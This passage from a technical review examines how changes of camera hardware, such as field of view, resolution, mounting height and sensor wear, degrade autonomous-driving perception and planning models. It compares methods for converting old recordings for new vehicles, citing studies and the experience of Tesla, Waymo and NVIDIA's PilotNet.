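In an image 1,600 pixels wide, an 80° lens has a focal length of 953 pixels and a 60° lens one of 1,386, so objects appear 1.45 times as large through the 60° lens. In the ground-contact formula, Z = fH / (v − v₀), distance is proportional to *f*. A model trained with the 80° lens therefore places an object 20 m away at about 14 m when it receives images from the 60° lens. A model trained with the 60° lens places the same object at 29 m when it receives images from the 80° lens. Moving a camera between heights of 1.1 and 1.6 m causes the same errors.

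In *UniDrive*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the loss for the camera-only version of BEVFusion. They drove the same routes in the CARLA simulator with eight camera rigs, using 250 scenes per rig for training and 250 for testing. Every camera had a resolution of 1,600 × 900 pixels. The table shows the results for a detector trained on six 80° cameras. The distances are estimates from the formula, and the scores are the study's measurements.

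| Test rig | Focal length in pixels | Estimate for an object 20 m away | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 80° cameras, as in training | 953 | 20.0 m | 66.7 |
| Six 80° cameras, placed differently | 953 | 20.0 m | 63.3 |
| Five 75° cameras | 1,043 | 18.3 m | 30.4 |
| Six 70° cameras | 1,143 | 16.7 m | 16.4 |
| Six 60° cameras | 1,386 | 13.8 m | 1.8 |
| Eight 50° cameras | 1,716 | 11.1 m | 0.4 |
| Four 95° cameras | 733 | 26.0 m | 3.8 |

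The score falls as the distance error grows. Li and colleagues stored their data in the nuScenes format, and under the nuScenes scoring rules a detection more than 4 m from the real object does not count as correct. If they also used those rules, a distance error of about 6 m is enough to explain why the detector found almost nothing with the 60° lenses. The number of cameras also varies in the table, but another pair of rigs suggests that it matters less. A detector trained on five 70° cameras and one 110° camera scored 63.9 on that rig and 67.5 on six 70° cameras, so its score did not fall on a different rig whose lens type was in its training data.

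Changes in camera position lowered the score less in this study. Moving and turning the 80° cameras lowered it by 3.4 points in one direction of transfer and 5.9 in the other. A detector trained with cameras at 1.6 m lost more than 10% when Li and colleagues tested it at other heights between 1.4 and 2.5 m. They conclude that lenses are the greatest difficulty, but this ranking depends on the size of the changes tested. Narrowing the field of view by 20° is a drastic change, whereas a 20 cm change in height is small. Kumar and colleagues found that lowering the camera by 0.7 m was enough to ruin a detector's score.

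Two years later, Bader and colleagues confirmed the effect of the lens when they found near-total failures with unfamiliar fields of view, though again only in simulation. Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss by converting all images to the view of a shared virtual camera, so the failure is partly avoidable.

### Resolution

An object of height *h* at distance *Z* is about *fh*/*Z* pixels high in the image. With a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 80 m away is 21 pixels high. An older sensor with half as many pixels in each direction behind the same lens halves *f*, and the same pedestrian is 11 pixels high. Lower resolution therefore affects small, distant objects first, such as pedestrians far down the road, the lettering on signs and the lit lamp of a traffic light.

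The labels on old recordings can carry this limit over to a new camera. Annotators leave out pedestrians who are too small to recognise in a blurred image, so a model trained on those labels may learn to treat such small shapes as background. It would then miss a distant pedestrian even when the new camera resolves them.

Engineers usually resize the images to a common size because a different pixel count also changes *f*. Shrinking the new images discards the extra detail that the newer camera captured. Enlarging the old images makes their geometry match but adds no detail, so objects in the training images stay blurred.

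Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, compared the effects of lower image resolution and a narrower field of view. They ran seven driving models, which plan a path from camera images, on recorded drives from Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. They either cropped the borders of each image or reduced its resolution, keeping 56% of the pixels in both cases, and measured how far the planned path moved from the one planned on the original image. Cropping moved the path 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lower resolution did. For six of the seven models, the path moved less when the resolution was reduced to one ninth of the pixels than when cropping removed only 19% of them.

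This result does not show that low resolution is safe. In most frames, the path for the next few seconds depends on the lane and the nearest vehicles, which remain visible in a coarse image, so an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how a model would handle a pedestrian 80 m away. A planned path can also change without getting worse. Huang and colleagues therefore tested narrower views in a simulator where the models steered the car. With 60% of each image's width and height left, the share of routes with a collision rose from 7% to 40% for the model TCP and from 0% to 20% for SimLingo. Both models still completed about as much of their routes as before, so a score based on progress would not have shown the increase in collisions.

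### Colour, exposure and processing

An image sensor measures only the amount of light, so colour cameras place a tiny filter, usually red, green or blue, over each pixel. Some car cameras replace the green filters, or both the green and the blue ones, with clear ones that let in more light. This helps at night but makes colours harder to tell apart. With only red and clear pixels, a red lamp stands out, but a green lamp looks much like a white one. A model trained on full-colour images may therefore confuse traffic lights, street lamps and the coloured borders of signs in images from such a camera.

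Exposure determines how much light the sensor collects for each image, and dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts that one image can reproduce. At night, a headlight can be well over 10,000 times brighter than a pedestrian in dark clothes beside it. A sensor with a smaller dynamic range records either the headlight as a white patch or the pedestrian as black. A very short exposure in bright sunshine can also miss an LED traffic light, which flickers too fast for people to notice. If the exposure falls between two pulses, the light appears off in the image although it was on.

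Engineers can darken or clip a new image to resemble an old one, but they cannot recover a pedestrian from pixels that an old sensor recorded as pure black or white. Old night-time recordings are therefore less useful for a system with a better camera than one would expect from their number.

The camera's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges, balances the colours and assigns a display brightness to each measured value. In a simple version of that last step, a surface with 5% of the maximum brightness gets the value 65 out of 255 with a gamma of 2.2 and 48 with a gamma of 1.8, both common settings. A supplier can change such settings in a software update, so images from the same camera can change.

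Compression saves storage by discarding fine detail. At high compression, JPEG leaves visible 8 × 8 pixel blocks and smears faint edges. Like low resolution, compression removes small, low-contrast objects. It also creates a mismatch if engineers train the model on compressed recordings but the model in the car receives uncompressed images.

How much darker or more compressed images affect a model depends partly on its training. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a model called TransFuser, one trained in a simulator and one trained on real drives. Darkening and JPEG compression changed the planned paths of the simulator-trained version 1.5 to 4.9 times as much as those of the other version. In a second pair of models there was almost no difference, but random variation between runs made that comparison unreliable.

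Retraining on new recordings can at first make this weakness worse. When Huang and colleagues trained the simulator version further on 1,000 real frames, its sensitivity rose 2.4-fold for darkening and 3.4-fold for compression. Meanwhile, the average error between its paths and the human driver's fell from 8.0 to 1.4 m as the number of frames grew to 20,000. A manufacturer that checked only the error on its new recordings would have seen improvement and missed the rise in sensitivity.

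### An unsuitable camera on a real van

Huang and colleagues also tried public driving models on a full-size electric van whose factory camera differed from the cameras in the models' training data. Its horizontal field of view was only 24.7°, while the models that plan from images needed at least 64°. Its fixed exposure was also wrong for the conditions. During a 24-minute recording, the median pixel had the maximum value of 255, and more than half the image was saturated in 97% of the sampled frames. The camera was unsuitable even though it had more pixels (2,448 × 2,048) than the wide-angle camera that the researchers added (1,920 × 1,080).

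They first repeated the comparison of cropping and reduced resolution with images from the added camera, converted to a 64° view. In 285 short samples, or windows, of the drive, cropping moved the planned paths of five models by 0.42 to 1.61 m, and reduced resolution moved them by 0.08 to 0.68 m. The effect of cropping was 2.4 to 6.4 times as large, so the pattern from the recorded city drives also held on this van.

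The researchers then gave the models images from both cameras while a person drove a lap of a 1.66 km loop. They chose the lap with less overexposure, though 32% of the factory camera's frames were still more than half saturated. For all five models, the paths planned from the two views differed 1.13 to 2.11 times as much in turns as on straight road. In turns, four models planned paths further from the driver's actual path with the factory camera than with the added camera. DriveVA was 2.60 m off after two seconds with the factory camera, compared with 0.97 m with the added camera. The fifth model, ReCogDrive, planned paths closer to the driver's with the factory camera.

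Only 22 of the 889 windows contained a turn, and they came from a single lap with six corners. Neighbouring windows from the same corner are similar, so the comparison has fewer than 22 independent cases. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Huang and colleagues attribute the additional error in turns to missing view, which is plausible because a narrow camera cannot capture the road around a corner. But other differences may also have contributed. They gave the factory image to the models unchanged, so everything in it appeared nearly three times as large as in a 64° view. The factory camera was also 0.62 m higher, and its images were partly overexposed. Engineers could correct the apparent size by placing the narrow image at the right scale inside a wider frame, but the side street would still be missing.

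Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) has a similar limit. With images cropped to 60% of each dimension, it left ReCogDrive with a gap in turns equal to about 20% of the improvement from the same training on full images. This gap was within the statistical uncertainty, but with a crop to 30%, it was 77% of that improvement and clearly above zero. In turns, even the 60% crop left the car's position two seconds ahead outside the image in 79.7% of frames.

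### Tesla's move from Hardware 3 to Hardware 4

Tesla fitted an equipment set called Hardware 3 from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Its successor is Hardware 4, or AI4. According to *How to Check If Your Tesla Has Hardware 3*, a guide on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, the front cameras' resolution rose from 1,280 × 960 pixels to 2,896 × 1,876, and the new cameras' red tint improves performance in low light. Tesla also replaced the three 1.2-megapixel front cameras with two 5-megapixel ones, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported.

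Tesla at first adapted the new images to the old model. At the June 2024 shareholder meeting, which the news site Teslarati transcribed, chief executive Elon Musk said that Hardware 4 was running Hardware 3 "in emulation mode". The car magazine autoevolution explained that Tesla shrank the images from the new cameras so that networks designed for Hardware 3 could process them. Singh adds in *What's Coming in Tesla FSD V13* that Tesla had trained version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) on images from Hardware 3 cameras.

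This allowed Tesla to use its existing recordings in the new cars immediately, but the images lost detail. If both cameras cover the same angle, shrinking an image from 2,896 to 1,280 pixels wide reduces a pedestrian's height from 50 pixels to 22, so the better camera adds little range.

Musk announced at the same meeting that Tesla would split the training later that year and use a new computing cluster for Hardware 4 video. Version 13 was the first software for the new cameras' own images. Tessie's *Version 2024.45.25.5* (2024) reproduces its December 2024 release notes, which list "full-resolution AI4 video inputs", networks designed for them and 4.2 times as much data. The notes do not state how much of that data Tesla recorded with the new cameras or whether enlarged Hardware 3 images remained in the training set. It is confirmed that Tesla reused Hardware 3 data through version 12 and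 then needed Hardware 4 video to use the new cameras fully.

The older cars faced the opposite problem as the software changed. In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 could not drive without human supervision, citing its computer's memory bandwidth, which is one eighth of Hardware 4's. He offered owners who had bought FSD an upgrade to Hardware 4, including a new computer. Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You also need to replace the cameras, unfortunately". Musk did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the current networks expect images from the new cameras.

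Old images can remain suitable when a vehicle's computer changes. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) describes two further revisions of the Hardware 4 computer, one already in production and one planned for 2027, with more memory or additional chips. Recordings from before such a revision still match later images as long as the cameras and their image processing stay the same.

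### Waymo's fifth and sixth sensor generations

Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, cut its cameras from 29 to 13 and its lidars from five to four between the fifth and sixth generations. The old sensors are on the Jaguar I-PACE and the new ones debuted on a van called the Ojai, so their positions changed too. The new cameras use a 17-megapixel sensor that, according to Waymo (2026), has a larger dynamic range and works better in low light than other car cameras.

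Waymo describes its data reuse positively but briefly. When Waymo (2024) presented the new sensors, it said that its driving system learns from the whole fleet, "including previous hardware generations", and that this "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models. By then, the new sensors had covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Waymo expected to start driving without a person behind the wheel in about half the time, but did not say what period it was using for comparison. Driverless operation began in February 2026, 18 months after the announcement, and Waymo (2026) invited its first public riders that May.

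So Waymo had to drive again with the new sensors, but it has not published how this driving was split between training and testing, or accuracy figures for a model trained with and without the old data. Some old recordings probably come from cameras with no direct counterpart in the new rig. For example, Waymo (2020) described fifth-generation cameras for objects close to the car and others for looking around a truck ahead. The new rig covers the same surroundings with fewer than half as many cameras.

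Lidar recordings raise a related problem. A lidar calculates distances from the reflections of its laser pulses, so it has no focal-length error like a camera's, but a new generation of lidar changes how densely the points fall on an object. If the scan lines are 0.2° apart, about ten of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 50 m, and at 0.1° about nineteen do. A model trained on sparse scans may recognise objects less well in dense ones. If a model trained on dense scans is used with a sparser lidar, a distant pedestrian may have too few points to be detected.

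Lidar range and artefacts also change between hardware versions. Waymo (2021) increased the range and resolution of its short-range lidar for trucks, where the sensor sits higher. For the sixth generation, Waymo changed how the lidar illuminates a scene to prevent distorted points near highly reflective signs, so older recordings may contain those distortions. Huang and colleagues did not test two models that need lidar on their van, because its lidars differed in model and mounting from those used to record the training data.

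### Wear during years of use

As a camera ages, its images also become less like those it recorded when new. Manufacturers mostly collect training data with new, clean cameras, whereas the cameras on customers' cars spend years exposed to stone chips, road salt and worn wiper blades. Unlike a change of camera generation, this change is gradual and differs from car to car, so a test on one new vehicle does not reveal it.

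Haze on a lens or windscreen scatters light from bright sources across the whole image. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 15 units against a background of 10, the contrast is (15 − 10)/10, or 0.5. When scattered light from headlights adds 15 units to both, the difference is still 5, but the contrast drops to 5/25, or 0.2. The same windscreen may therefore cause no trouble in daylight but hide a pedestrian in the glare of oncoming headlights. Scratches add streaks around lamps, which can cover a nearby brake light or change the apparent shape of a traffic light.

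Defective pixels are permanently dark, bright or noisy, and their number tends to grow as the camera ages. A few defects among several million pixels rarely matter, and the camera's software can replace a known defective pixel with the average of its neighbours. Problems are most likely at night, when a bright defect can resemble a distant lamp, or the replacement can erase a real lamp that is only a pixel or two across.

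Heat, vibration and ageing adhesive can also shift the lens relative to the sensor. The shift can blur the image slightly, and small objects are then the first to be missed. It can also move the optical centre, which makes distance estimates wrong, as camera tilt does. This slow change is called camera drift, and factory calibration does not account for it.

Huang and colleagues simulated dirt on cameras by blacking out a random rectangle in every camera image in a driving simulator. At medium severity, the share of routes with a collision rose by about 30 percentage points for models with only forward-facing cameras, but did not rise for models with six cameras around the car. At high severity, all the models failed. Additional cameras therefore help as long as another camera still covers the blocked area. Real dirt is usually blurred and partly transparent, so black rectangles show the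 effect of a blocked view better than the effect of a smeared one.

Testing a model without letting it control the car can be misleading. While a person drove the van, the researchers blacked out both side views given to a model called LTF. In the turn, the position LTF planned for four seconds ahead was typically 0.77 m from the path the person drove. When LTF steered the van itself with the side views blacked out, it left its lane in both trips, although it had completed all five trips with the full view.

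Cleaning can restore a dirty camera but not a scratched one. Waymo equips its sensors with cleaning systems and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited. In late 2024, Singh reported that Tesla's software used the wipers to clean a front camera only when dirt blocked it fully. Cars also struggled to stay centred in the lane when low sun blinded the side cameras. Tesla planned to improve both in version 13.

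Training on degraded images is another remedy, but its benefit for worn cameras is hard to establish. In *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System*, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2024) trained a traffic sign detector on clean images from CARLA and tested it under altered conditions. Its precision was 58.27%, compared with 97.5% for a version whose training included altered images. The test used only four images of each sign. The altered images covered changes in light, weather, season and camera, but the paper gives no separate result for each, so most of the gain may come from training on fog and darkness.

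## Converting old recordings for a new vehicle

A manufacturer that moves or replaces its cameras can still use its old recordings. The street is the same whichever car recorded it, so a label that places a pedestrian 20 m ahead of the car stays correct and only the image has to change. The simplest methods shift the pixels of the old image, while more complex ones rebuild the scene in 3D and render a new image from it. Manufacturers can also train the model on many viewpoints or add a small set of recordings from the new vehicle.

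Converting an image normally requires the old camera's calibration, which may be missing from the archive. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes Rig3R, a model from the British company Wayve that estimates camera positions from the images and works even without data about the rig.

### Moving pixels to a standard camera

PilotNet, an experimental NVIDIA system that steers a car with a single neural network, is an early example of conversion to a standard camera. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, describe three steps. The software first removes the lens distortion. It then shifts the pixels so the image appears to come from a standard position, 1.47 m above the rear axle and 1.77 m in front of it, where most of the recording cars carried their camera. Finally, it crops the image to a 53° view that ends at the horizon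 and shrinks it to 209 × 65 pixels. Images from every car go through these steps in training and on the road, so the network always receives the same kind of picture.

If a camera only turns or gets a new lens, software can calculate the new image without knowing how far away anything is, although it cannot fill in areas outside the old view. If the camera changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the software needs a distance for every pixel. PilotNet's software assumes the world is flat and gives each pixel below the horizon the distance at which its line of sight would meet the road. It treats everything above the horizon as infinitely far away, so that part of the image does not shift.

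The flat-ground calculation works for the road surface but not for anything that stands on it. For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is lowered from 1.6 m to 1.1 m, and a pedestrian 1.7 m tall stands 20 m away. In the old image, the feet are 80 pixels below the horizon and the head is 5 pixels above it. The calculation correctly moves the feet to 55 pixels below the horizon but leaves the head where it was, although a real camera at 1.1 m would show it 30 pixels above. The converted pedestrian is therefore 60 pixels tall instead of 85. At a distance of 5 m, the pedestrian would be 100 pixels too short. If the camera moves sideways by 0.5 m, the foot of a lamp post 5 m away shifts by 100 pixels while its top stays in place, so the post appears to lean.

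Shifting pixels also cannot show what the old camera never recorded. A camera mounted 1 m further forward may show a pedestrian just past the front of a parked van. The old image contains only the side of the van, and the conversion stretches those pixels across the gap. Bojarski and colleagues consider such differences small for road more than a few metres ahead. They checked their conversion by moving a camera between two known positions, converting both images to the same view and subtracting one from the other. Where the conversion was correct, the result was close to zero.

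By 2020, PilotNet could steer for about 500 km on highways before a person had to take over. But the conversion handles the road surface well, which is mostly what lane keeping depends on, and distorts the upright objects that a pedestrian detector needs.

UniDrive, the method behind the recovery from lens changes mentioned earlier, extends the idea to whole camera rigs. Li and colleagues define a set of virtual cameras and fill in their images pixel by pixel. For each pixel, the software calculates where its line of sight would meet the ground. If that point is closer than a set distance, the software uses it. Otherwise, it places the point on a curved wall at that distance, so distant buildings and vehicles stand upright instead of lying on the road. It then finds the point in the real cameras' images and copies its colour, blending the colours if several cameras recorded it. The pixel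 mapping doesn't depend on what is in the scene, so a car could store it once and apply it to every frame.

An optimisation procedure tries many arrangements of the virtual cameras and keeps those that move the corners of labelled objects least from their correct directions, with more weight on distant objects. Simply placing all virtual cameras at the centre of the roof also helped, but the results varied much more between rigs.

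The table shows the mAP of a detector trained on six 80° cameras, without and with the virtual cameras.

| Test rig | Without virtual cameras | With virtual cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Six 80° cameras, as in training | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Six 80° cameras, placed differently | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Five 75° cameras | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Six 70° cameras | 16.4 | 68.9 |
| Six 60° cameras | 1.8 | 59.6 |
| Eight 50° cameras | 0.4 | 61.2 |
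| Four 95° cameras | 3.8 | 55.9 |

The recovery is large, probably because most of these rigs differ mainly in their lenses, and images can be converted between lenses without estimating distance. Some loss remains, since a detector trained directly on the 60° cameras without virtual cameras scored 69.3, almost ten points more than the converted result. For two of the four training rigs, conversion also lowered the score on the rig's own images, which did not need converting, by 4.7 and 6.0 points. All these results come from one detector in a simulator with accurate calibration.

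### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

Neural rendering replaces the assumption that the ground is flat with a learned 3D model of each recorded scene. A common form is the neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives a density and a colour for any point in space. To produce a pixel, the software samples points along that pixel's line of sight and adds up their colours, weighted by density. Training adjusts the network until the calculated pixels match the recorded ones. The software can then calculate what a camera in a different position would have recorded.

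Embacher and colleagues used such a method to convert the SUV recordings in CamShift, their simulated dataset, for the subcompact's cameras. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Learn a 3D model of each scene from all its images, the camera calibration and the labelled 3D boxes.
2. Render the original SUV views and compare them with the recorded images as a quality check.
3. If the quality is good enough, render the same scene from the subcompact's camera positions.
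4. Train the detector on the rendered images with the existing labels.

The labelled boxes separate moving objects from the static street. Embacher and colleagues also tried a method that learns this separation without boxes, but moving objects looked distorted from the new cameras. Learning one scene took about 1.5 hours, so the 700 training scenes would take a single machine about six weeks.

A manufacturer with only its SUV recordings can run the quality check only on the original views, where the rendering is best, so the check can understate the error in the new views. In a comparison on a small subset of scenes, the average squared pixel error was nearly twice as large in the new views as in the original ones. Embacher and colleagues could measure this because the simulator also provided true images from the subcompact's cameras.

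On the subcompact, conversion reduced the average loss from 18.5 to 7.8 mAP points, but the gains varied widely. The losses in the table are relative to the same detector trained on subcompact images taken directly from the simulator.

| Detector | Loss before conversion | Loss after conversion | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 7.9 | 27.5 |
| PETR | 28.7 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
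| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 12.4 | 0.1 |

Position estimates improved more consistently. The average increase in translation error fell from 0.34 m to 0.09 m, and the increase for StreamPETR fell from 0.61 m to 0.02 m.

Rendering itself reduces accuracy, because it loses detail and adds artefacts. Detectors trained and tested on rendered images scored on average 5.1 points lower than those trained and tested on the simulator's images from the same positions. For BEVFormer on the subcompact, the difference was 9.2 points, about as much as the accuracy it still lost after conversion. The change of viewpoint had reduced its accuracy relatively little, so the loss from rendering cancelled most of the benefit of conversion.

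When Embacher and colleagues trained BEVDet on rendered SUV images and tested it on original SUV images, its score fell from 44.2 to 24.6, although the camera positions were the same. The other five detectors lost only 4 to 6 points in the same experiment. BEVDet must therefore have learned something from the rendered images that does not hold for original images. Conversion still reduced its translation error on the subcompact from 1.05 m to 0.77 m, so the corrected geometry helped it locate the objects it detected. A manufacturer with a detector like BEVDet should look for a better renderer before converting a whole archive.

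### Generating what the old camera never recorded

A NeRF has little information about surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked car. Several methods from 2026 fill these gaps with generative models, which have learned from large amounts of video what such surfaces usually look like. *RigRecast* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the video from a single front camera, the camera's calibration, and the 3D boxes and paths of the road users the camera recorded. It builds complete 3D models of these vehicles and pedestrians, places them in a reconstructed street and renders the result for the new camera. A video generator then repairs holes and restores realistic surfaces, using the original video as a guide.

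The test is unusually direct because the recording vehicle carried seven cameras. Han and colleagues generated the views of the other six in 196 clips and compared them with the real images. Their main score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the areas occupied by road users overlap in the generated and real images. Across three front and side cameras, their method averaged 0.63, compared with 0.31 for the best of six other methods. The advantage comes partly from the 3D paths, which the other methods did not receive in the same form. In a test on 20 clips, removing the completed 3D models lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.32.

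The overlap declines as the new camera turns away from the old one. It was 0.72 for a telephoto camera facing the same way, 0.59 at 70° to the side, 0.54 at 140° and 0.38 for a camera facing backwards. A low overlap in training images means that a vehicle's labelled position differs from its position in the image. Road users that the front camera never recorded are missing from the generated images. If the old car also carried a lidar, its labels may include a cyclist who does not appear there, and the detector would learn to report cyclists on an empty road.

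RigRecast processes each new camera separately, so the same car can look different in neighbouring views. *GenOne* (2026) avoids this by producing all camera views from one shared representation of the scene. Adapting it to the public Waymo and Argoverse datasets took 2,500 steps of further training. Video length has also been limited, but *DriveRender* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) produces up to 60 seconds of video along a new camera path.

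Some methods need even less from the original recording. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks into views from other positions, including from another vehicle. *AnyScene* (2026) generates all six surround views from a 3D grid of occupied space, and can also add virtual cameras. The generator has to invent more when the recording contains less. An invented but plausible cyclist adds useful variety to training data, but does not record what happened on that street. A good overlap score also does not show that a detector trained on these images will work better on the new vehicle, the effect Embacher and colleagues measured.

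### Training on many viewpoints

Developers can vary the camera during training so that the model works on a range of vehicles, instead of converting recordings for one vehicle. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this without rendering in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*. They simulated turning each camera by a random angle and used the bottom points of labelled boxes to calculate how the image should change.

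The detector also handles changes of lens. It predicts a scaled distance, proportional to the true distance divided by the focal length, then multiplies it by the actual camera's focal length. The same object looks equally large at 20 m through the 80° lens discussed earlier and at 29 m through the 60° lens. The scaled distance is the same in both cases, so the network can give the same output, and the multiplication then accounts for the difference in true distance.

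VR-Drive, the image-based planner with the lowest collision rates in the earlier comparison, trains on rendered viewpoints. During training, its network estimates the depth of each pixel and turns the images into a cloud of small coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussians, in a single pass. Software then renders this cloud from a random camera position, up to 0.7 m lower, 1 m higher or 1 m further forward, with up to 10° of tilt in one direction and 5° in the other. Learning each scene separately would take too long for training. Cho and colleagues did this for their test images, and each sequence took more than eight hours.

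The planner receives either the original or the rendered images. A memory carries detected objects from one viewpoint to the next, which forces the network to describe them in a way that does not depend on the camera. The network then learns to extract the same features for an object from the rendered image as from the original, which limits the damage from rendering errors. These errors are probably larger than they would be if each scene were optimised separately, since methods that do this consistently produced better new views than single-pass methods on *MV2* (2026), a dataset of real scenes recorded by several vehicles at once.

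Cho and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Without any of them, the path planned with shifted cameras was on average 0.91 m from the human driver's path. Learning to reconstruct the scene, without using the rendered images for planning, made almost no difference (0.90 m). Using the rendered images for planning reduced the deviation to 0.79 m, and the complete method reduced it to 0.68 m. The variety of viewpoints therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and the additional training techniques account for the rest.

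The range of viewpoints matters too. The deviation was 0.82 m when the range was too narrow to include the test positions, while a wider range than necessary did no harm. A manufacturer should therefore choose a range that covers every vehicle it might build. The method also depends on accurate calibration, which Cho and colleagues name as its main limitation.

The planners also drove in the CARLA simulator, where small errors can accumulate. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. With shifted cameras, VR-Drive averaged 88, compared with 48 for the same planner without the new parts. The test used only a fifth of a standard set of short routes, and VR-Drive scored higher with three of the five camera shifts than with the original cameras. Differences of ten points may therefore be due to chance, but the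 40-point difference between the two planners is hard to explain that way.

Recording with several real rigs avoids rendering errors. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a CARLA study by Stelzer and colleagues in which planners trained on several sensor configurations coped better with a mismatch. But Bader and colleagues found that data from a mixture of rigs can do worse than data from only the most similar rig. PilotNet used a cheaper method, in which each recording car usually carried three cameras side by side, so each drive provided three real viewpoints.

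### A small set of recordings from the new vehicle

Developers can also fine-tune the old model on a limited set of recordings from the new vehicle. These images come from the new vehicle's own cameras, so they have no rendering errors, and they reflect how it steers and brakes. Whether this is practical depends on how much new data it takes.

Wayve has published one of the few figures on adapting a driving model to a new vehicle. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reports that performance on a new vehicle platform improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from that vehicle. One car could record 100 hours in a few weeks of driving, though this is about 18 times the length of nuScenes. The figure comes from a company release, which Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* reproduces. The improvement is also hard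 to judge without the starting point, since a model that fails constantly can improve eightfold and still fail too often.

The Canadian company Waabi says its self-driving system needed no such data. According to Waabi, the system learned to drive on one truck model, the Peterbilt 579, and then drove a Volvo VNL with different sensors without new recordings or fine-tuning. This is the company's account of its own product, and both vehicles are heavy trucks with high cabs, so the camera height probably changed less than it would between an SUV and a subcompact.

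A small new dataset can correct the geometry but contains few rare events. A hundred hours of ordinary driving may include no wheelchair user at dusk, so the model's ability to detect one on the new vehicle still depends on the old recordings. The new data may also cover too narrow a range of conditions. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the PilotNet team tuned its network with recordings from the demonstration course, made in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it no longer stayed in its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. Recording more data and quickly retraining the network solved both problems. On a public road, the sunshine would have been the triggering condition for a functional insufficiency that the fine-tuning had not removed.

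Fine-tuning and conversion therefore complement each other, because converted recordings supply rare objects in roughly the right geometry, while new recordings supply real images from the new cameras. None of these studies measures how many hours of new recordings would still be needed after a good conversion, although that figure would affect a manufacturer's budget most.

### Converted recordings as test evidence

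Manufacturers would also like to test on converted recordings, because a new vehicle has covered few miles and its test data contain few dangerous situations. Old recordings include situations that nobody would stage with a real pedestrian, the correct answers are already known, and every vehicle can be tested on exactly the same scenes. Wayve already uses generated scenes in this way. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's GAIA-3 model can convert scenes between vehicle rigs for evaluation, and the company says early studies found that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving.

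PilotNet is the clearest case against converting recordings this way. The team tested its networks on recorded drives, using the same flat-ground conversion to produce the view from wherever the simulated car had steered. For years the results matched performance on the road, but in 2019 the real car became less stable while the test scores kept rising. One clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane perfectly followed lane changes that had been included in the test recordings by mistake.

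The networks had learned to use the distortions. A leaning lamp post shows how far the simulated car is from the original driver's path, so a network can follow that path without using the lane markings. Bojarski and colleagues found the same behaviour even on artificial images of a completely flat world, where the only clues were pixel-level effects too subtle for people to notice.

They then developed a test for it. A driver covered the same stretch of motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that follows the road should steer to the centre in both recordings, while one that follows the distortions drifts towards the driver's side. The score is

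½ · |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| · 100%

Here *y_L* and *y_R* are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two recordings, *ȳ* is their mean, and *h_L* and *h_R* are the driver's distances. If the driver was 1 m off centre in each recording and the network was 0.5 m off on the same side as the driver, the score is 50%. Networks trained to reproduce the human driver's path often scored above 50%. When the team trained networks to follow the labelled lane centre instead, the score fell below 5% and the car drove well on the road.

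The CamShift results show a similar problem. On the subcompact, BEVDet trained on rendered images scored 38.4 on rendered test images but only 29.5 on the simulator's own images. PETR scored 36.6 and 35.1. A team that tested only on rendered images would choose BEVDet, although PETR is clearly better on the images the car would receive. BEVFormer's two scores were almost equal, so a conversion error can distort one model's test score without affecting another's.

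In both examples the models had also trained on converted images, so they could have learned the artefacts. A model trained only on camera images would avoid this problem, but it might do worse on converted images simply because they look unfamiliar. Embacher and colleagues did not test such a model on converted images. Selecting the test scenes can introduce a further bias. Cho and colleagues removed four of 150 sequences because they rendered badly. If crowded scenes are harder to render, removing badly rendered sequences makes the test easier.

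Converted recordings are safer to use for training than for testing, because a later test on real images can expose the errors they introduce. If they are used for the final test, there is no later check before the vehicle is on the road. They can still help engineers find faults. If a model misses a pedestrian in a converted scene, engineers can check whether the image or the model caused the error. A pass should count only if the manufacturer has shown that converted and real images lead to the same errors for that model and vehicle. To do this, the manufacturer could mount the old and new camera sets on one car, convert the images from the old set, and compare object by object what the model misses in the converted images and in the real images from the new set. Converted recordings would still leave out a pedestrian whom a parked van had hidden from the old camera, so the manufacturer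 needs recordings from the new vehicle to test those cases.

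## Images of roads that have since changed

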